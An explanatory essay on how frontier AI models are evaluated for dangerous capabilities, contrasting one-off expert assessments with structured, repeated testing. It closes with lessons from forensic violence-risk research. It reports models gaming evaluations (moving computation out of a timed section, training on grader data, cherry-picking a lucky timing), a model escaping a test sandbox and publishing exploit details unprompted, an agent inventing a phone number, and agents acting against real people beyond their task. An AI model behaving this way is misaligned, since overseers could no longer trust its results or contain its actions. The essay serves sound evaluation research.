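# Evaluating frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: single assessments and structured, repeated evaluation

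## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and how can one be done?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would materially help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a weapon. Evaluators usually test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models develop their abilities during training, sometimes unintentionally, rather than having them programmed one by one, so the main way to learn what a new model can do is to give it tasks and observe how it performs. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

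In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed adding tests for dangerous capabilities to the existing tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. They wanted developers to check both whether a model has such capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully.

### From a question to a decision

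An evaluator might want to know whether a particular model could attack a company's network unaided. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the AI Security Institute, part of the British government, approached this question in spring 2026 for a new model from the American developer Anthropic.

The institute used small exercises, called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests only one skill, but a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute had built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker must take 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute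 estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

Evaluators gave the model access to the network, instructed it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

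The institute concluded from this that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has a way in. It did not make a stronger claim because the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, May 2026) reported a new figure of six completions in ten attempts from the institute's latest round.

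Anthropic could have released the model to everyone, released it behind added safeguards, or held it back. It decided against general release, according to its *System Card* (2026), the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety tests. The main reason it gave was its own finding that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave access only to eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations, for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Outside testers, including government organisations, had also examined the model, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment.

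No rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt, but the company says the restriction did not stem from that policy. Evaluation results can also stop work long before release. Shevlane and colleagues argued that sufficiently worrying results should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way.

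### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

The network test measured capability, which is what the model can do when someone directs it and gives it the means. Propensity is how likely the model is to do something. An incident from Anthropic's testing of an early version of Mythos Preview gave evidence of both. A simulated user told the model to break out of a secured test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, which showed capability. It then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked, which is evidence about propensity.

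A better-aligned model can pose more risk. A model is well aligned, roughly, if it behaves as its developer intended. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explained that people give a more capable model harder work and less supervision, so its rare lapses can do more damage.

Safeguards are barriers around a model, such as filters that block certain requests, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. They don't remove the model's underlying capabilities. Anthropic later released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. An evaluator who tested only Fable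 5 would learn how well the safeguards hold, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore often measure capability on a version with the safeguards removed, as Anthropic did in its biology trials of Mythos Preview, and assess the safeguards separately.

Risk also depends on the world outside the model. Safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and a test score measures neither. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares two results that show the gap. In one study, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with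 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Writing the protocol is a real capability, but causing harm would also require materials, equipment and practical skill. The trial cannot show whether newer models would help more in the laboratory. The same model may also be of little help to a novice but considerable help to a team that already has a laboratory.

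A capability finding is therefore one input to a risk judgement. Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, where "evaluation" means only judging whether a risk is acceptable. Test results are used in the analysis stage, and someone must still make that judgement and act on it. Anthropic found Mythos Preview more capable than its predecessors in matters relevant to known chemical and biological weapons, yet rated the risk very low, though not negligible, because it considered its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its rating depends as much on the safeguards as on any test of the model.

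### Four choices behind "single or repeated"

People often describe an assessment as single or repeated, as if the evaluator had one choice to make. There are four.

- Is it structured? In a structured evaluation the evaluators fix the question, tasks, procedure, scoring and interpretation before they see the results. In an unstructured assessment they reach a judgement without a fixed protocol, task set or scoring rule, often from one session or a few.
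- How many runs does it have? Repeated runs are many attempts by the same model at the same task under the same conditions.
- On how many dates does it take place? Re-evaluation means testing again after time has passed, or after the model, its tools or its use have changed.
- Is it cooperative or adversarial? A cooperative test takes the model as it comes. An adversarial one tries to get from it what a determined and capable attacker could get, which requires elicitation: drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

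These choices are independent. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic had Mythos Preview try each task once, so the test was structured but had a single run. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of 35 challenges. A specialist who chats with every new version of a model makes repeated but unstructured assessments. A test can be run a thousand times and still not be adversarial, if no evaluator supplies good tools or tries to get around the model's refusals.

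When an expert spends an afternoon testing a model, the session is usually unstructured. The expert can pursue whatever looks interesting, but another expert might pursue something else. Anthropic, for example, gave outside partners a pre-release copy of Mythos Preview to test as they saw fit. Evaluators can add structure with a rating scale. In Anthropic's biological red-teaming (testing in which people or programs play the attacker), more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

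In an automated test suite, a program sets the tasks and marks the answers. These tests are easy to repeat, so Anthropic could run its automated biology tests on several snapshots (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and report the highest score. But a suite can become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges on every attempt, and Anthropic concluded that the set is no longer informative about frontier models.

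An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists with no weapons background to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol at 18 critical points, where any single failure would ruin the procedure. The twelve participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the ten who used Opus 4.6. Six participants had only the internet, and their protocols were significantly worse than those of the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8, which no group reached. With groups this small, one or two unusually able participants could shift an average, and Anthropic adds that conditions differed somewhat between groups.

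The Frontier Model Forum writes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that its member companies face a trade-off between automated tests, which are quick but often give an incomplete picture, and expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which take longer but provide evidence that bears more directly on real risk.

| | Structured? | Runs | Dates | Adversarial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's afternoon | Usually not, though a rating scale adds some structure | One session or a few | Usually one | As far as the expert's skill and intent go |
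| Automated test suite | Yes | One or many per task | Easy to repeat on each new version | Only if evaluators work at elicitation |
| Uplift trial | Yes | Usually one per participant | Harder to repeat, because of time and cost | In part: participants try hard to succeed, but they are rarely trained attackers |

### How a test can be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements or different assessors give the same answer. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure, including in real use. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, in its Cybench work, Anthropic found grading errors that had counted successful solutions as failures. Such errors can recur each time the test is repeated, making the scores consistent but too low. They are also an example of bias, which is error that pushes results in one direction and does not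 shrink with more measurements.

A false negative occurs when a test misses a capability that the model has. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an old but unusually clear example. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and repeated steps, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a success shows the model can do at least that much, but a failure is weak evidence that it can't. After a false negative, a developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, and the harm then falls on people who had no part in the decision.

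A false positive credits the model with a capability it lacks. In one exercise, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to speed up the training of a language model, and found that Mythos Preview had moved the relevant computation outside the timed section, which raised its score without making the training faster. Anthropic checked the records and excluded such attempts, but a less careful evaluator would have reported the inflated score. False positives cause expense and delay, and they can keep a useful tool from defenders, who need the same skills to find and repair flaws. Whether a false positive is worse than a false negative depends on the decision. A developer that restricts access by mistake can widen it later, but it cannot undo what attackers did with a model while they had access.

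### The subject and the examiners

Evaluators usually do not tell a model that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When they write up the finding, nobody argues the model's side. The developer may contest a result, but in its own interest. By contrast, a person who undergoes a medical or psychiatric examination normally knows about it, and can usually ask for a second opinion or dispute the report.

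Developers do much of the testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues considered this essential because a company's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. Independent research organisations also test models. For example, METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release.

Government institutes also evaluate models. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department and neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye points out in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. It gets access before release under voluntary agreements. In October 2026, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A month earlier, the institute had disclosed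 a statement from Anthropic that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model.

Safety incidents can also interrupt this work. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents, to which it had given internet access for a cyber evaluation, had taken sustained action against real people beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute explained that by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and could resume most of its testing.

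## What can a single, unstructured assessment show?

A single, unstructured assessment can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it can rarely show that a model lacks one. Developers still use such assessments to conclude that a capability is absent, partly because the newest models pass so many fixed tests that the tests no longer rule much out. Developers then have to rely on the impressions of people who have used the model.

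### Probing, demonstrations and polls

An expert can assess a model just by using it to see what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two ways its experts did this when the institute was new. In scenario-based probing, the expert checks whether the model can help with a set of known steps, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert starts from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far the model can get. Scenario-based probing is more structured because the experts choose the steps beforehand. But both kinds of probing often covered fewer areas than the institute's automated tests, and the experts usually tested each scenario only once.

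Expert probing has since become more structured, at least at Anthropic. In February 2026, more than a dozen biology experts probed Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic summarised their views in prose. They generally agreed that the model sped up research, but found that it invented citations and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. A summary like this doesn't show how many experts disagreed, or how strongly. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, panels of experts scored the model on standardised rubrics, which are written marking guides. Anthropic could then report that the chemistry experts rated the model's help above the median rating from biology. Rubrics make scores easier to compare, but two experts may still ask the model different things.

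In a one-off demonstration, someone gives a model a single hard task and reports what happened. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of these. In one, the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent about $20,000 having Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

A developer can also poll its staff or outside experts on what they think the model can do. A poll is cheap and can cover work that is too long or too vague for a test, but it measures people's beliefs about the model rather than the model's performance.

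### Why a success proves more than a failure

One genuine success proves that a model can carry out an attack, because there only needs to be one way of getting it to do so. A single failure doesn't prove that the model can't, because that would have to be true for every prompt, tool, budget and attempt, and the failure covers only one combination of these.

Claude Mythos Preview completed a full attack on the AI Security Institute's simulated network in three of ten attempts. If 30% is its true success rate, an evaluator who made only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail.

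Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can never complete the attack and a 50% chance that it succeeds three times in ten. One success would show that the model has the capability. After one failure, the probability that it has the capability is still 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1), or about 41%, because a capable model would usually fail too. Ten failures in a row would lower the probability to about 3%.

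Even then, the ten failures are evidence only about the model's performance under the conditions of the test. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a low-level piece of code, and estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model's best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. An evaluator who had only the standard scaffold would have concluded that the model could not do 40-hour work.

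Failing a task is better evidence that a model falls short when the task is much easier than the dangerous activity. Anthropic used to rely on a set of AI research tasks for this reason, since a model that couldn't do them probably lacked skills it would need to automate research as a whole. But Anthropic reports that its recent models pass nearly all of these tasks, so the set no longer provides evidence that a model falls short, and passing it doesn't prove that a model can automate research.

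A success also has to be genuine. In a forecasting exercise, Anthropic discovered that Mythos Preview had found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them. In another session, the model had finished making a program faster, but then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. It recorded an unusually quick 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a typical time of about 7.58. Someone demonstrating a model can similarly publish only the run that worked. That run still proves that success is possible, but the audience cannot tell how many attempts it took.

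### The case for a few deep trials

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a small number of long, realistic trials can reveal abilities that large test suites miss. They call these trials open-world evaluations, and identify them by five dimensions:

- **Openness.** The trial takes place among live users, services or platforms, rather than in a sealed test environment.
- **Complexity and duration.** The task would take a person days or weeks, and later steps depend on earlier ones.
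- **Number of tasks.** There is one task, or few enough for people to inspect each closely.
- **Human intervention.** People may help when the model meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation.** The evaluators mainly study the logs, which are records of what the model did, instead of calculating a single score.

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation is open-world. Kapoor and colleagues count the C compiler as one, even though Claude built it in a sealed environment, because the work was one long task that people monitored and judged by its quality.

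The main argument for single, unstructured assessments is that they can help find a model's upper bound, meaning the most it can achieve under good conditions. Evaluators need many trials to estimate a model's average performance, but only a few, with enough time, money and help, to find its upper bound. A model may fail a test because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) or because a service limits how often it can send requests. Evaluators can clear such obstacles by hand in a single trial, but not across hundreds of tasks. For dangerous capabilities, the upper bound is often what matters, since an attacker can solve the CAPTCHA and try again.

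Kapoor and colleagues add that test suites can make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators can specify a task precisely enough to mark it automatically, developers can train models on very similar tasks. A model may then do well on the test without being equally good at real work.

To try out the approach, the researchers asked an AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself, to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called OpenClaw. They kept the app simple because they were more interested in whether the agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, forms and review that publication involves. Their main criterion for success was whether the app was published, and they also counted how often people had to step in.

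The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in the surrounding software. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the researchers had already given it. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went towards checking whether Apple had replied.

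The logs recorded behaviour that a pass mark would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. It also found, unprompted, a way to check for Apple's reply that cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval was weak evidence of quality.

The researchers had told the agent that they were testing it. They reasoned that this could affect its behaviour, but that a success would prove the capability either way. They had also told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number.

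Although a breathing app is harmless, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, because people might use agents to flood the store with spam. One run was enough to justify that warning, but it couldn't show how many of a spammer's submissions Apple would accept.

Informal use of a model can also reveal abilities that its test scores don't show, because an expert can notice an ability that nobody has designed a test for. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the range that Anthropic's cyber tests could usefully measure. Anthropic's staff still saw signs of cyber skills that earlier models lacked and that the staff hadn't expected until later.

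### What a demonstration leaves open

Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't rank models reliably, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. Other researchers may not be able to reproduce a run exactly. An agent with internet access may also find the answer online instead of working it out. Later agents will have more material to find, which makes comparisons over time unreliable.

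When people are allowed to help, it can also be hard to tell how much of the result is the model's own work. The researchers decided that the software crash in the app experiment was not the agent's fault, but they acknowledge that this was a judgement call. Studying the logs takes expertise and time, and even a careful reader can miss something when the logs of a long task run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

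The quality of documentation also varies between demonstrations. Almost every published example that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed lacked at least one important element: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or the cost alongside the result.

The C compiler shows how people can disagree about a result when no one has clearly stated what is being measured. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and it passed 99% of a demanding set of standard tests. Yet it was less efficient than GCC, an established compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts compared the result with what earlier models could do, while critics compared it with the work of a competent compiler engineer. A second run would not have settled the argument, because the two sides used different standards.

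### A staff survey as evidence

The app experiment supported a positive finding, whereas Anthropic used a staff survey to support a negative one, that Opus 4.6 could not do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic's policy at the time set this capability as a threshold because the company was concerned that such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk could no longer keep up. Because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests for this threshold, Anthropic said its determination rested primarily on the survey.

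Sixteen members of Anthropic's technical staff took part in the survey. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of the models. This time Anthropic deliberately included others, such as staff in infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. But it noted that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

The survey asked whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would give Opus 4.6 a better than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do so. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would matter, although it broadly expected a model above the threshold to receive many.

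Several of those five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In the published result, 0 of 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

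Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. Asking people to clarify conflicting answers was reasonable, but any of the other eleven who had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction had no chance to correct their answers. The follow-up could therefore lower the number of positive answers but not raise it.

*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines the survey closely because Anthropic also relied on it in a report on the overall risk from its models. METR had seen the questions and a summary of the follow-up. It worried that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard.

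METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero. Sixteen such answers are compatible with anything from no risk to a substantial one. METR also thought the wording might steer people, since a heading above the main question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

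The reported total was also wrong. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) explained that one of the five had not directly answered the question and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was fifteen people below 50% and one with no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a relevant field. It thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish the conclusion, and would probably have disagreed if it had had only that evidence.

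Anthropic acknowledged much of the uncertainty. It described its case as weaker than for any previous model and said that the margin to the threshold was unclear. It also decided to prepare a report on sabotage risks, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The survey answer therefore affected Anthropic's actions less than it would have if the company had treated it as final.

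### What later models were judged on

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Of 18 participants, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic did not follow up this time, but suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had.

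The survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic had changed its threshold to whether a model could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The official responsible for these decisions made that judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to set out the basis for the judgement in a way others could inspect.

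To illustrate the judgement, Anthropic published what it considered representative examples of the model's mistakes. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model was writing, some of which the model had missed even after the user asked it to check its facts. The examples are useful evidence of how the model tends to work, but they are individual failures, so they do not establish what the model could do with better tools or closer checking.

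Anthropic also wrote that the survey was consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The blogger Zvi objected that this was the wrong question. A survey supports a negative finding only if a model with the capability would have been unlikely to get the same answers. If staff would have answered similarly about a model slightly above the threshold, their answers can't distinguish that model from one slightly below it.

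For Mythos 5, Anthropic again cited extensive internal use, but also measured the pace of its AI progress. It found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. METR also tested the model and reached a consistent conclusion. These checks mattered because Mythos 5 was more capable than its predecessors. For Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic had relied on its finding about a more capable earlier model. That is sensible if the earlier finding was right, but any mistake in it would carry over to the later models.

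### How far to trust expert judgement

Experts can disagree widely even about a model they have all used. In the Opus 4.6 survey, staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The model may have helped some people more than others, because they did different jobs. Anthropic noted that the estimates were lower than in earlier surveys of heavy users, so the choice of participants can affect the result.

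METR doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It bases this on its own randomised trials with software developers, which compared what the developers believed with what happened. It is especially sceptical when people estimate what a model they have hardly used could do with better tools, as the main question in Anthropic's survey required. Psychologists have studied similar problems for decades in judgements of how dangerous people are.

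Different kinds of biology assessment also gave mixed results for Opus 4.6. The experts who probed the model found it useful for working quickly and broadly, and it scored better than Opus 4.5 on a range of biology tasks. But in an uplift trial, participants who used Opus 4.6 got slightly less help than those who used Opus 4.5, and their protocols had slightly more critical errors. The experts may still have been right, because a model can speed up reading and brainstorming without making a laboratory protocol more likely to work. However, someone who had only the experts' impressions might well have expected Opus 4.6 to do better in the trial.

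### Too few trials or too little structure?

One way to tell these problems apart is to imagine repeating the assessment a hundred times in exactly the same way. An error that would shrink comes from having too few trials, while one that would remain probably comes from the assessment's design.

| Error | Example | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing an ability that appears only sometimes | One failed attempt by a model that succeeds three times in ten | Too few trials |
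| Not knowing how often the model succeeds | One app published in one attempt | Too few trials |
| Ranking two models by luck | One run of each agent on an open-ended task | Too few trials |
| Judging a result by different standards | Enthusiasts and critics of the C compiler | Too little structure |
| Offering answers that are too coarse | "Below 50%" as the lowest option in the staff survey | Too little structure |
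| Rechecking only some of the answers | The follow-up with five of 16 employees | Too little structure |

The app experiment had a clear criterion for success, and the researchers had fixed faults during two dry runs. Its main weakness was that they ran it only once. The staff survey had few participants too, but METR rated the small sample as only a minor issue. It rated the coarse answer options and the doubts about people's calibration as significant, meaning that they added meaningful uncertainty without overturning the conclusion. If Anthropic had asked 1,600 people the same question, the lowest answer option would still have covered everything from 0% to 50%.

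METR recommended that future surveys offer an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for more neutral wording, more participants, and a clearer account of how long each person had used the model and what access they had.

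## What has research on judging dangerous people found about structure?

Structured methods predict violence somewhat better than an expert's unaided judgement, but even good ones wrongly label many people as dangerous. Forensic psychologists, who assess people for courts, prisons and secure hospitals, know this because they can follow people for years and see who becomes violent. AI evaluators have no such record of outcomes to check their findings against, so the research on people is a useful comparison but can't prove anything about AI.

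### Clinical, actuarial and structured professional judgement

In unstructured clinical judgement, a psychiatrist or psychologist decides which factors to consider, how much each one matters, and what to conclude about the person's risk. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out that "unstructured" can mislead, since clinicians may follow a structure of their own. But that structure varies between clinicians, and a clinician may not use the same one for every patient. The method is quick and flexible, and for many years it was the usual way to assess risk.

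In actuarial scoring, researchers follow a group of people, find out which measurable facts went with later violence, and give each fact a number of points. An assessor then adds up a person's points by a fixed rule and looks up the total in a table showing the share of people with that score who reoffended within a set period. The weakness is that these rates come from the original group and may not hold for others. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a guide for forensic psychologists, gives the example of a score that went with a 40% rate of violent reoffending. Someone with that score elsewhere may have a different chance of reoffending, because treatment, supervision and local rates of violence differ.

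In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates a fixed set of risk factors that research has linked to violence, then judges the overall risk instead of applying a formula. A widely used example is the HCR-20, which has 20 historical, clinical and risk management factors. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* tested it on 100 people who had returned to the community after courts found them not guilty because of a mental disorder. Assessors using the current version also consider how relevant each factor is to the person, describe the circumstances in which that person might become violent, and recommend ways to manage the risk.

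Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, place these methods on a continuum, from assessments made without rules to assessments made entirely by rules.

### How large is the advantage?

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate in 1954 by reviewing 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones, such as those from an equation. In all but one, the mechanical method did about as well as the clinician or better.

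Later researchers pooled many more studies. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 studies and found statistical predictions about 10% more accurate than clinical ones, with a much larger advantage in roughly a third of the comparisons. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 67 and found an advantage of 13% overall and 17% for violent or criminal behaviour. Both reviews included judgements unrelated to danger, such as people's suitability for jobs. Ægisdóttir and colleagues described the evidence for statistical methods as "not overwhelming".

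The evidence about violence was also weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, examined nine systematic reviews and 46 of the studies behind them. They rated 89% of those studies as having a high risk of bias. Only 12 studies compared a risk assessment tool with unstructured judgement in the same sample of people. In 19 studies, the researchers inferred clinicians' predictions from legal decisions instead of asking for them. If an assessor recommended release, they assumed the assessor thought the risk was low. The comparison may also have favoured the tools, because researchers always did the structured ratings, whereas most unstructured judgements came from professionals at work.

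A newer meta-analysis deals with several of these problems. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues included only studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgements. They registered their plan in advance and found 31 such studies, with 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias. This is the best evidence so far that structure helps, although "significantly" here means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large.

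Researchers often measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. By a common convention, 0.56 is a small effect, 0.64 a medium one and 0.71 a large one. In the older meta-analyses that the 2021 review examined, unstructured judgement usually fell in the small range. Structured tools can also fall short of a large effect. Ryland and colleagues (2025) pooled 29 studies of tools that police use, covering more than 256,000 people, and found an AUC of 0.67.

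A structured tool does not guarantee better judgements. In *Is It Safe?*, Bartelink, de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues tested one for judging whether children are safe. Professionals who used it agreed with each other no more reliably than those who didn't, and their judgements were no more valid.

Feedback may also matter. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that untrained people recruited online could predict whether real defendants would reoffend about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, which clinicians seldom do. When Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 without feedback, the tools did significantly better than people did.

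### A formula or a final judgement?

Psychologists still disagree about whether the assessor should make the final judgement. Supporters of actuarial scoring argue that discretion brings back the inconsistency that structure was meant to remove. In 1998, Quinsey and colleagues called for actuarial methods to replace clinical judgement completely. Supporters of structured professional judgement reply that a court can't learn from a number what might lead someone to violence or how to prevent it. Many actuarial tools also rely heavily on facts about a person's past, which treatment cannot change.

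Most large comparisons have found little difference in accuracy between the two approaches. Singh and colleagues (2011) reviewed 68 studies with 25,980 participants and found that they performed comparably. Chevalier (2017) compared the summed score with the assessor's final rating in 69 samples and found a statistically significant difference in only eight. Chevalier also found that adding the final rating to the score improved predictions, which suggests that assessors notice something the sum leaves out.

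Researchers still disagree about whether actuarial tools work better than structured professional judgement. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) found that actuarial tools outperformed unstructured judgement by a wider margin than structured professional judgement did, and Ryland and colleagues found that actuarial tools did better in police work. Perhaps much of the benefit of structure comes from making every assessor consider the same relevant facts, and less from how they combine them.

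### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000, or 5%, are truly dangerous. A test is 90% sensitive, meaning that it flags 90% of the dangerous people, and 90% specific, meaning that it clears 90% of the others. It will flag 45 of the 50 dangerous people, but also 95 of the 950 who are not dangerous. Of the 140 people flagged, only 45 are dangerous:

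0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%.

The 5% is the base rate, the share of people in the group who are dangerous before anyone is tested. The same test gives very different results when the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Dangerous people flagged, per 1,000 tested | Other people flagged, per 1,000 tested | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
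| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 24% | 216 | 76 | 74% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

A low base rate also makes a reassuring result look more impressive than it is. In the 5% example, more than 99% of the people the test clears are harmless, but someone who cleared all 1,000 people without testing them would be right in 95% of cases.

Real tools are less accurate than the one in this example. Fazel and colleagues (2012) combined data on 24,827 people from 13 countries, of whom 24% offended over an average of 50 months (Medical Xpress, 2012). Of the people whom tools for violent offending classified as high risk, 41% went on to offend violently, compared with 9% of those classified as low risk. Whether a tool was actuarial or used structured professional judgement made no significant difference. These results could support looking more closely at a person classified as high risk,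 but they are weak grounds for detaining someone on the score alone.

### Experts who lean towards their side

An expert can follow a structured method and still be biased. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the same offenders' files and score each offender on two established risk instruments. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

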